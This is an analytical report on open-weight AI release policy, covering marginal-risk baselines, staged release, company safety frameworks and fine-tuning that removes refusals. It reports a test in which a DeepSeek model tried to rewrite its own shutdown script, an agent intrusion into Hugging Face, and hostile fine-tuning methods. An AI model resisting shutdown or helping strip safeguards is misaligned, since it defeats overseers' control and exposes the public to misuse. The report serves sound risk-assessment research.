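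Gated download, in which only approved recipients get the weights, is much closer to publication than to hosted access. If a developer sends the weights to 100 recipients and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Vetting recipients lowers that figure, but the developer can withdraw access later only if it has kept the weights in-house.

### The value of being able to wait

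Economists use the term "real option" for the chance to put off a decision that is costly to reverse. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models how an AI company times ordinary product updates, and finds that it makes cheap, reversible patches often and expensive, hard-to-undo changes less often. Publishing weights is an extreme case of a hard-to-undo change, because a developer can open up a restricted release later but cannot recall weights that others have copied. Wrongly holding back a harmless model deprives people of some months of benefits, while the harm from wrongly publishing a dangerous one can continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

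Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying an open release deprives society of 10 units of benefit, and that there is a 2% chance the model has a dangerous capability the tests missed, which would cause 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from publishing now is 2% of 1,000, or 20 units. If delay avoids 80% of that, because the developer discovers the capability in time or defenders prepare for it, it prevents 16 units of expected harm, which is more than the 10 units of benefit lost.

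Now suppose equivalent open models already exist. Most people who would misuse the new model can use those instead, so holding it back prevents only 20% of the harm. Waiting then prevents 4 units of harm but still loses 10.

| | No equivalent open model | Equivalent open models exist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 20 | 20 |
| Share that waiting avoids | 80% | 20% |
| Harm avoided by waiting | 16 | 4 |
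| Cost of delay | 10 | 10 |
| Better choice | Wait | Release |

With these figures, waiting is worthwhile whenever it avoids more than half of the harm. The weights cannot be recalled in either column, and only the baseline differs. Irreversibility is therefore not a separate reason to refuse a release, on top of the marginal risk. It makes an error about the marginal risk more serious, and it matters very little if the release adds no risk.

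A developer can also be wrong about the baseline. If it thinks there is an even chance that the supposed equivalents are as useful to misusers as its own model, waiting saves either 16 units or 4, an average of 10, which is the same as the amount lost by delaying. So the developer should publish only if it thinks the chance is better than even. Because nobody can undo the first publication of a dangerous capability, that publication also changes the baseline for every later developer, moving them from the left column to the right.

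Nobody can put reliable figures on a real model in this way. Zhang quotes Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model anyway, but it could still add safeguards or ban users if the doubt proved justified, which a developer that published weights with the same doubt could not do.

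### Abilities that grow after release

An assessment that is right on the day of release can also become wrong later, as people build better software around a model, let it make more attempts at a problem, and train it further. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much these changes can improve a model on a small budget. They turned Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight coding model, into a hacking agent that issues commands, reads the results and tries again. They tested it on security puzzles from a competition for high-school students, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text.

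The imagined attacker had eight hours of computing on an H100, a type of AI chip, and no help from experts or a stronger model. Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of improvement:

- running the agent repeatedly until it solved the puzzle;
- allowing it more steps in each attempt;
- having the model revise its instructions after a failure;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

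Within this budget, they raised the agent's success rate by more than 40%. An agent that had solved 50 puzzles in 100 would then solve more than 70. OpenAI and Anthropic had allowed repeated attempts in their own tests, 12 per puzzle for o3 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither had let the model train itself or improve its workflow.

The gain would probably be smaller in a real attack. Extra attempts and steps brought diminishing returns, and they help only when failed attempts have no consequences. A login page that locks after several wrong passwords does not allow hundreds of tries, so an attacker would have to practise on a copy and then succeed on the real page within a few tries. Most of the five techniques work on a closed model too, but its provider can notice the repeated attempts and stop them.

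Later improvements also raise the baseline, because better software makes older open models more useful too. If old and new models improve equally, the new model's marginal risk stays the same while total risk rises, with no new release to assess. If the new model benefits more than the old ones, the assessment at release was too low. Tse and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of the second problem. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still talk the model out of its refusals, and fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. They want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change, including a change in the model's ability to use tools. Once the weights are published, developers can use a bad result only to warn defenders and inform the next release, whereas they could add restrictions to a hosted model.

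### What waiting costs, and whom it delays

Advocates of openness reply that withholding a model also does lasting damage. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open-weight models, warns that without strong open models, expertise may become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. The impossibility of recall also has a benefit, since people who host a model themselves keep access to the same version and don't depend on anyone else (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). A hospital that has tested one version for its own use, for example, can keep running it even if the provider stops offering it.

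Withholding may also delay the wrong people. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group might steal a closed model's weights, buy access through an intermediary, or distil the model, which means training another one to imitate its answers. The volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of software can rarely do any of that. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a mathematical model. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is:

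chance of still lacking a substitute = e^(−λt)

If the model is equally useful to sophisticated adversaries and defenders, an open release adds more to the abilities of the group that is more likely to still have no substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits for a substitute of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have none, so the release would add more to the defenders' abilities.

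Release is not necessarily better overall. Opportunistic attackers, who have few resources, mostly cannot get a substitute, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey includes both possibilities, along with a separate penalty for irreversible losses, and compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards did best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

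Commey's assumptions are not estimates from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 32.3% of cases when Commey widened the ranges and in 7.7% when Commey narrowed them. The useful result is a list of things nobody has measured, such as how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how many attackers could act only after a public release.

In one incident, defenders did need weights of their own. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI later identified the main driver as one of its internal research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM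 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey notes, however, that such a fallback could be a private copy for vetted responders rather than a public release.

### Theft, obsolescence and outside scrutiny

If someone steals or copies a closed model, the developer loses the option that waiting was meant to preserve. In the earlier example, waiting saves 16 units if the weights stay secure. If a leak would wipe out that whole saving, waiting beats release only when the chance of a leak is below 37.5%. Poor security therefore weakens the case for holding a model back, though it is also a reason to improve security. A thief who keeps the weights secret spreads the capability less than a developer who publishes them.

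Another reply is that published models soon become obsolete. This is partly true of hacking, since a model that finds a particular set of flaws becomes less useful once companies fix them. It is much less true of biology, because instructions for making a pathogen still work after a better model comes out. Obsolescence also does little to reduce the risk if people abandon the old model for a more dangerous open one.

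Publishing weights also makes it easier for researchers to find a model's flaws, as Bengio agrees. Thinking Machines argues that researchers know how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. They found, for instance, that much of the effect of safety training lies in the first few words of an answer. Such discoveries help developers build the next model and may reveal weaknesses in closed ones, but they do not repair the copies people already have. Researchers also made these discoveries without needing anyone to publish the most capable model of the day, so the discoveries are a stronger reason to have some good open models than to open every model.

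### Staged release

Developers use staged release to try to get some of these benefits before they give up control. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It withheld the full version over fears of misuse, then published those weights 264 days after announcing the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model and published the weights 11 days later.

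The delay protects people only if defenders make use of it. In Commey's model, selected defenders receive early access and deploy protection at a rate μ, while adversaries find substitutes at the rate λ. The chance that a defender finishes before an adversary finds a substitute, and before publication at time τ, is:

chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 for deployment and 0.95 for substitution, defenders have a 66% chance of a head start if the window is 264 days and a 7% chance if it is 11 days. Even a long window helps little if defenders deploy slowly and adversaries find substitutes quickly. With rates of 0.5 for deployment and 4 for substitution, a full year gives defenders only an 11% chance, and a longer window barely improves it.

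Hosted access during the window also reduces the loss from delay. If it provided half of the benefits people would otherwise lose, waiting would lose 5 units in the earlier example instead of 10. Publishing would still be slightly better when equivalent open models exist (a loss of 4 units, against 5 for waiting), but waiting would be far better when they do not (a loss of 5 units, against 16 for publishing).

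An essay by Thinking Machines describes such a path in some detail. The company proposes widening access only when the evidence supports it, and asks both whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against its misuse are ready. Its founder, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI when that company withheld GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

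| Stage | Purpose | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access for defenders | Find weaknesses and repair systems | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks | Yes |
| Access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers | Study how it fails and what it can do at worst | Yes, unless someone copies the weights |
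| Monitored public access | Observe misuse before removing controls | Yes |
| Open weights | Let anyone run, study and change the model | No |

The stages have no fixed order, and a model need not reach the last one. Hosted fine-tuning carries more risk than ordinary hosted access because users can change the model's behaviour. The provider can still monitor them, however. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, likewise favours tiers over a choice between open and closed.

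Thinking Machines published the essay on 31 July 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had announced its first model, Inkling, and released the full weights the same day. The company's own evaluations of Inkling had covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had also tested the model before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company had also fine-tuned the model to see the worst it could do.

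Thinking Machines compared Inkling throughout with open-weight models that people could already download, and concluded that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond theirs. It added that matching existing capabilities was not sufficient, and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or its ease of customisation, could make a harmful ability easier to use. The comparison is careful, but its baseline still moves as new open-weight models are released. The essay also leaves open what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, and how to measure whether defenders are ready.

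The company followed its own proposal more closely with its next generation. On 5 November, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model that was at first available only through the company's hosted service. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. A week gives testers time to find a reason to stop, but leaves defenders hardly any time to prepare. That may be enough for a model that adds little, and Inkling 2 Small beat the already downloadable Kimi K3 on three of six tests of coding and AI research and lost on the other three. If a model had a dangerous ability that no open model yet had, a week's delay would still let the company cancel the release, but would leave little time to discover that it needed to.

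## What company policies and release decisions use as a baseline

Thinking Machines itself chose to compare Inkling with open-weight models already in circulation. Several larger developers have written comparisons of this kind into their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds one. Williams and colleagues reviewed the thirteen frameworks that developers had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

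| Company and version | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival that has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower the safeguards it requires of itself |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival with a highly capable system and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on several conditions |
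| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind may protect its weights less strictly |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other ways of bringing about the same catastrophe, including other advanced models | Whether the model reaches the "critical" level |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model counts as having a dangerous ability |
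| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model counts as having a dangerous ability |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat the marginal-risk comparison as a reason to depart from a default, so someone at the company has to decide to use it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon include the comparison in their definitions of danger. If their baselines include rival models, their standards loosen whenever another developer releases a comparable model, without anyone deciding to loosen them.

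Meta's test is the hardest for a model to fail. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model counts as critical only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". The first published model with a new dangerous ability should fail this test, but an equally dangerous model published later can pass, because the catastrophe could then happen without it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

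Amazon's clause is the most ambiguous. A baseline of internet search would hardly change from year to year, but "existing tools" could also include other companies' models.

The clauses can also affect one another. Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical level. Williams and colleagues point out that this may make Meta more likely to choose weaker safeguards, and that companies which compare themselves with Meta could then weaken theirs. Microsoft explicitly counts open-weight models in its baseline, so when Meta publishes weights, its judgement about benefits can affect what Microsoft treats as dangerous.

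### How the clauses changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any rival that passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, had no such clause, but the company added one in April 2025.

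Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and in September it removed that sentence. But in September it also loosened its rule for protecting weights from theft. The February wording, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version replaced this condition with a comparison to publicly available models that had weaker security.

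Between 2023 and 2025, these companies generally moved towards baselines that can shift over time. This change in the rules is the clearest documentary sign of a ratchet, but a clause that allows a company to lower its safeguards does not show that it has done so.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, Google DeepMind had by July 2026 added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of its models to its framework, and Meta had published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. These changes broaden what the companies look for but do not settle which baseline they should use. The institute also urged Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable, which outsiders would need to check results against any baseline.

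The developers who do most to set the baseline were missing from these policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Williams and colleagues list the same twelve plus Shanghai AI Lab. Neither list includes DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, although OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

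### Staying more protective than the rival

Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI explain why a rival's conduct should count. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already created a serious risk, the increase in risk from Anthropic would be "small". OpenAI reasoned that such a rival would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

OpenAI set more detailed conditions than Anthropic. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic similarly promised to remain more conservative than the other developer, and also promised to press the US government for regulation.

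OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's slows a race to the bottom but doesn't stop it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 80 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival's stop 50. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51 and still keep its promise. If the rival then dropped to 30, OpenAI could drop to 31. If two companies both made this promise, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's, so the decline would have to start with a developer that had not made it.

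The promise is easiest to keep when the rival's model is open-weight, because users can remove that model's safeguards and almost any safeguard on a hosted model is more protective. The remaining protection against the ratchet is OpenAI's condition about overall risk, but the company gave no figure for a "meaningful" increase.

Companies will also struggle to verify whether a competitor's closed model has passed a capability threshold, because this can be hard to determine even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

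OpenAI must announce a change, which makes its clause easier to police than the others and may also discourage the company from using it. Williams and colleagues warn that a company which recognises a risk, guards against it and later weakens the protection will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### The industry's position and the European Code

The Frontier Model Forum, to which all six companies belong, has not chosen between fixed and moving baselines. It says that a moving baseline could allow "risk creep", while a fixed one could put careful developers at a disadvantage. It adds that irresponsible developers can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing risky models.

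The two concerns apply at different stages of an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds. A developer checks the first, for dangerous abilities, before counting any safeguards, and the second, for whether the model is safe to deploy, once safeguards are in place. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment and considered a rival's conduct only when deciding what safeguards to require. Apart from the cost of the tests, measuring against 2023 puts a company at a disadvantage only if a rule requires it to act on the result. The Forum's worry is therefore a reason for flexibility about safeguards, but not for dropping the fixed measurement.

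Comparison with existing tools also helps determine which risks a safety framework covers, before either threshold applies. The Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework, and one is that the model creates "heightened" marginal risk instead of being about as effective as existing tools. A danger that earlier releases have made common could therefore drop out of a framework altogether.

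The European Union accepts a moving baseline for security, meaning the protection of a model's weights from theft. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats security separately from safety, meaning what a model might do. Commitment 6, on security, exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Williams and colleagues conclude that companies are apparently allowed to compare their models with open models on security, but that it is less clear whether they may do so on safety.

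The exemption is reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one, unless the stolen model is better at something dangerous. But each stronger open-weight release raises the level of ability that companies may leave unprotected. Extending the exemption to safety measures would be much harder to justify, because a company that removes safeguards from a popular service may expose millions of people who would never have downloaded an open-weight model.

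### The reasoning behind the release of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied marginal reasoning when deciding whether to release gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. In July it delayed the release for more safety testing. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and published the weights in August.

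Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, called this a moving target, though they granted in Transformer that the approach "may seem sensible". They objected to both the changing baseline and the lack of outside oversight, so neither a fixed baseline nor an outside auditor using OpenAI's baseline would have fully answered them.

OpenAI's comparison answers the question it faced as a single developer, which was what this release would add to models people could already download. Most developers have offered less. The weakness is the word "substantially", which leaves room for a series of smaller increases, and the conclusion doesn't indicate how many OpenAI would accept.

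The ratchet continues only if a later developer treats the models of 2025 as part of its own baseline. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have done so with the models they published within weeks of gpt-oss, but without comparable evaluations, outsiders "can only take their word for it", as the three critics put it. Thinking Machines recorded its baseline by comparing Inkling with the open-weight models of July 2026.

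OpenAI and Thinking Machines each judged a release against the open models of the day, eleven months apart. This shows that developers use moving baselines in practice, but not that risk rose between the two releases. If both companies were right, neither model added much risk, and any rise came from other models. Testing Inkling against the open models of August 2025 would give a better idea of how far the baseline moved between the two releases.

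### Proposals for a better baseline

The easiest fix is for developers to name the baseline they use, as Chen and Alaga recommended. That would remove the ambiguity in Amazon's clause, for example, but it would not limit how much risk a company accepts, because the company could declare a moving baseline and accept more risk as it rises.

Reporting against both kinds of baseline would reveal more. In the earlier illustration, the developer of the fifteenth model would have to report both the 0.2 percentage points it adds to the risk from the models before it and the new total, 3.0 points above the starting level. That total would not by itself prohibit the release, and the developer might reasonably reply that the other fourteen models were responsible for most of it. But a regulator would see the rise while there was still time to respond. This requires a second set of comparisons, which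 need not be large if the developer runs the same tests and old results are available.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to verify this. The promise is weaker than it sounds, because if standards fall across the industry, so does the level each company has promised to match. A model that is as safe as its predecessors can also still add to the total risk.

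Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want shared tiers instead. An assessor would ask whether a model at a given level of ability is safe to release under current conditions, and what extra protection it would need. More advanced models would face stricter requirements, and in some high-stakes fields only verified users might receive the weights. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the same think tank, argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety and not on precedent, among other things. That rejects the reasoning behind the ratchet, since a developer who points to the last release is arguing from precedent. But there is no agreement yet on where the tiers should begin.

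A ceiling on total risk would be the most direct repair, but it requires a measurement of total risk that does not exist. Tse and colleagues use limits on individual models as a substitute. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, divides models into three zones:

- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has maliciously fine-tuned, and the developer may publish the weights.
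- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release or access for approved users.
- Red: the model has crossed a red line, an outcome considered unacceptable in its own right, and the developer suspends the release.

To assign a model to a zone, an assessor considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what they could get it to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outweigh society's resilience. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no formula, so two competent assessors could put the same model in different zones.

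The zones still improve on a purely relative test. Comparison with other models determines how much testing a release needs, but the red lines determine whether it may go ahead. A model in the red zone stays there even if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. As with the sixteenth model in the earlier illustration, the developer may therefore have to hold back something useful that adds no risk. The red lines also apply to one model at a time, so several models could each remain below them and together do more harm than society would accept. The periodic review of cumulative trends matters for this reason.

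### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek, whose models had helped form the baseline for gpt-oss, published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. It reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but will now approve weights and hosted access separately, so a model cleared for its website will still need approval for public download. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will grade each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will compare each model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models.

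| Level | Position in a given area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, tests without external filters, consideration of phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

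Grading each area separately is better than ranking models overall. A model that trails its competitors on average may still lead them in biology, and an overall score wouldn't show that.

The policy requires a red-line analysis only when a model exceeds a moving baseline, so a model could cross a red line without being analyzed. In an invented example, DeepSeek scores hacking ability out of 100 and draws its red line at 70. If the strongest open-weight model scores 60, a DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If another developer then publishes an open-weight model that scores 80, DeepSeek's next model could score 75 and still be L1. It would be above the red line, but the rules for L1 would not require the analysis that would reveal this.

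Other parts of the policy narrow the gap. Liu (刘, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek will test every model without the filters that protect its hosted service before publishing it, and that L1 models must pass the applicable safety evaluations. The company has also committed not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. But requiring a red-line analysis at every level would close the gap more reliably.

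DeepSeek has also adopted a version of reporting against both baselines. For each harm it identifies, it will record the severity, likelihood and uncertainty, along with the model's marginal and cumulative contributions, according to Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. If DeepSeek calculates the cumulative figure from a fixed starting point, this would provide the record that a purely marginal test lacks. Much of that record may remain internal. Every model card, the document that accompanies a release, must name the risks assessed, summarise the results and give the reasons for publication, but DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. It also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits.

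The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, legal, product and the model developers, with outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. But the committee includes people whose work depends on releasing models. Liu doubts whether AI companies will strictly keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

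DeepSeek's recent conduct supports both optimism and doubt. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for skipping safety testing on its V3.2 model, but accepted that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI to assess a newer model, V4 Pro 0813. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

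In one test, the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down in 40% of cases without DeepSeek's filters and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. People who download the weights do not get the filters, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for an open release. DeepSeek commissioned the test and allowed its publication, which is better evidence of conduct than a policy text. But the results came out about a week before the policy, and they cannot show whether DeepSeek would hold back a model that its new rules put in L3. The first real evidence of that will come when DeepSeek has a model that is worth publishing but dangerous enough to be classed as L3.

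## Experiments on fine-tuning that removes safeguards

DeepSeek's new policy requires testing models without the filters used on its hosted service, but people who download the weights can also change the model itself. Training builds a model's refusals into its weights, and researchers have repeatedly shown that further training can remove them cheaply.

Removing a model's safeguards takes little fine-tuning because refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compared the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Even harmless fine-tuning, such as adapting a model to a company's documents, can accidentally weaken its refusals. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight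 text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so someone who wants an unguarded model may not need to train one.

Critics of open release conclude that an assessor should judge the most dangerous version of a model that other people could realistically make. AISI agrees that testing a model's inputs and outputs misses the risks of modification, and recommends estimating the worst case after hostile fine-tuning. The assessor has to consider only realistic modifications, because someone with unlimited money could train a dangerous ability into almost any model. That requires specifying who is modifying the model and with what resources. Zhang finds that developers often leave these details out.

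Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading, as OpenAI's gpt-oss shows. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the model on a set of long questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After they fine-tuned it, it scored above their 20% estimate for human experts. They pointed out that other developers had estimated the harm from recent open releases by reporting how often the model refused.

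In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested the biochemical and hacking abilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap in dangerous abilities between versions with and without safeguards was wider for larger models.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build a worst-case version of it themselves. They fine-tuned the larger of its two models, gpt-oss-120b, in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the researchers thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

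They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training tools, they removed the model's refusals almost completely without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, including by searching the web, and another in hacking. They wanted to know whether either version would approach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

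The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone could get by tricking the ordinary version. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
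|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above the models compared |
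| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | Three points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model was therefore below o3 overall, except on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports results for the final release instead of a near-final version, puts o3 slightly ahead on that test too. On four other biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. In biology, gpt-oss is better described as close to o3 than as well short of it.

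A model below High can still know a lot. The 80% in the table is the score from taking the answer most experts chose on each question, but every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the 80th percentile for individual PhD-level experts. The clearest remaining weakness was in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI's verdict relied heavily on tests of that skill. One outside reviewer suggested removing the published-protocol test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests did not.

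Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The version fine-tuned for hacking did slightly better than the original on professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that this version would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

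### Comparing gpt-oss with other open models

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but did not significantly advance them. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any fine-tuning of its own. The researchers did not compare gpt-oss with other open models on hacking, the study's second domain, so they measured its marginal risk over those models only in biology.

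The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added in biology. Wallace and colleagues could not afford to fine-tune every rival, so they compared their worst-case version with models that nobody had modified. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two open models get the following scores on a test of dangerous abilities:

| | As released | After hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
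| New model | 5 | 60 |
| Existing model | 40 | 55 |

If an assessor tests both models as released, the new one looks 35 points less dangerous. If the assessor fine-tunes only the new one, it looks 20 points more dangerous. The fair comparison is between the worst-case versions of both models, where the new one adds 5 points. Testing modified versions of both can therefore raise or lower the estimate of marginal risk to correct it. It also shows how dangerous each model is, which the 5-point difference doesn't measure.

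The baseline also moved during OpenAI's study. The company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have appeared to add more risk. But OpenAI was right that people could already download Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 by August.

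### What a better attacker could do

METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations METR made. METR was satisfied with the response to five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to the thresholds.

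The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Someone with far less money and skill could then build on those weights. The relevant budget may therefore be that of the best-funded group willing to share its work, even if that group means no harm.

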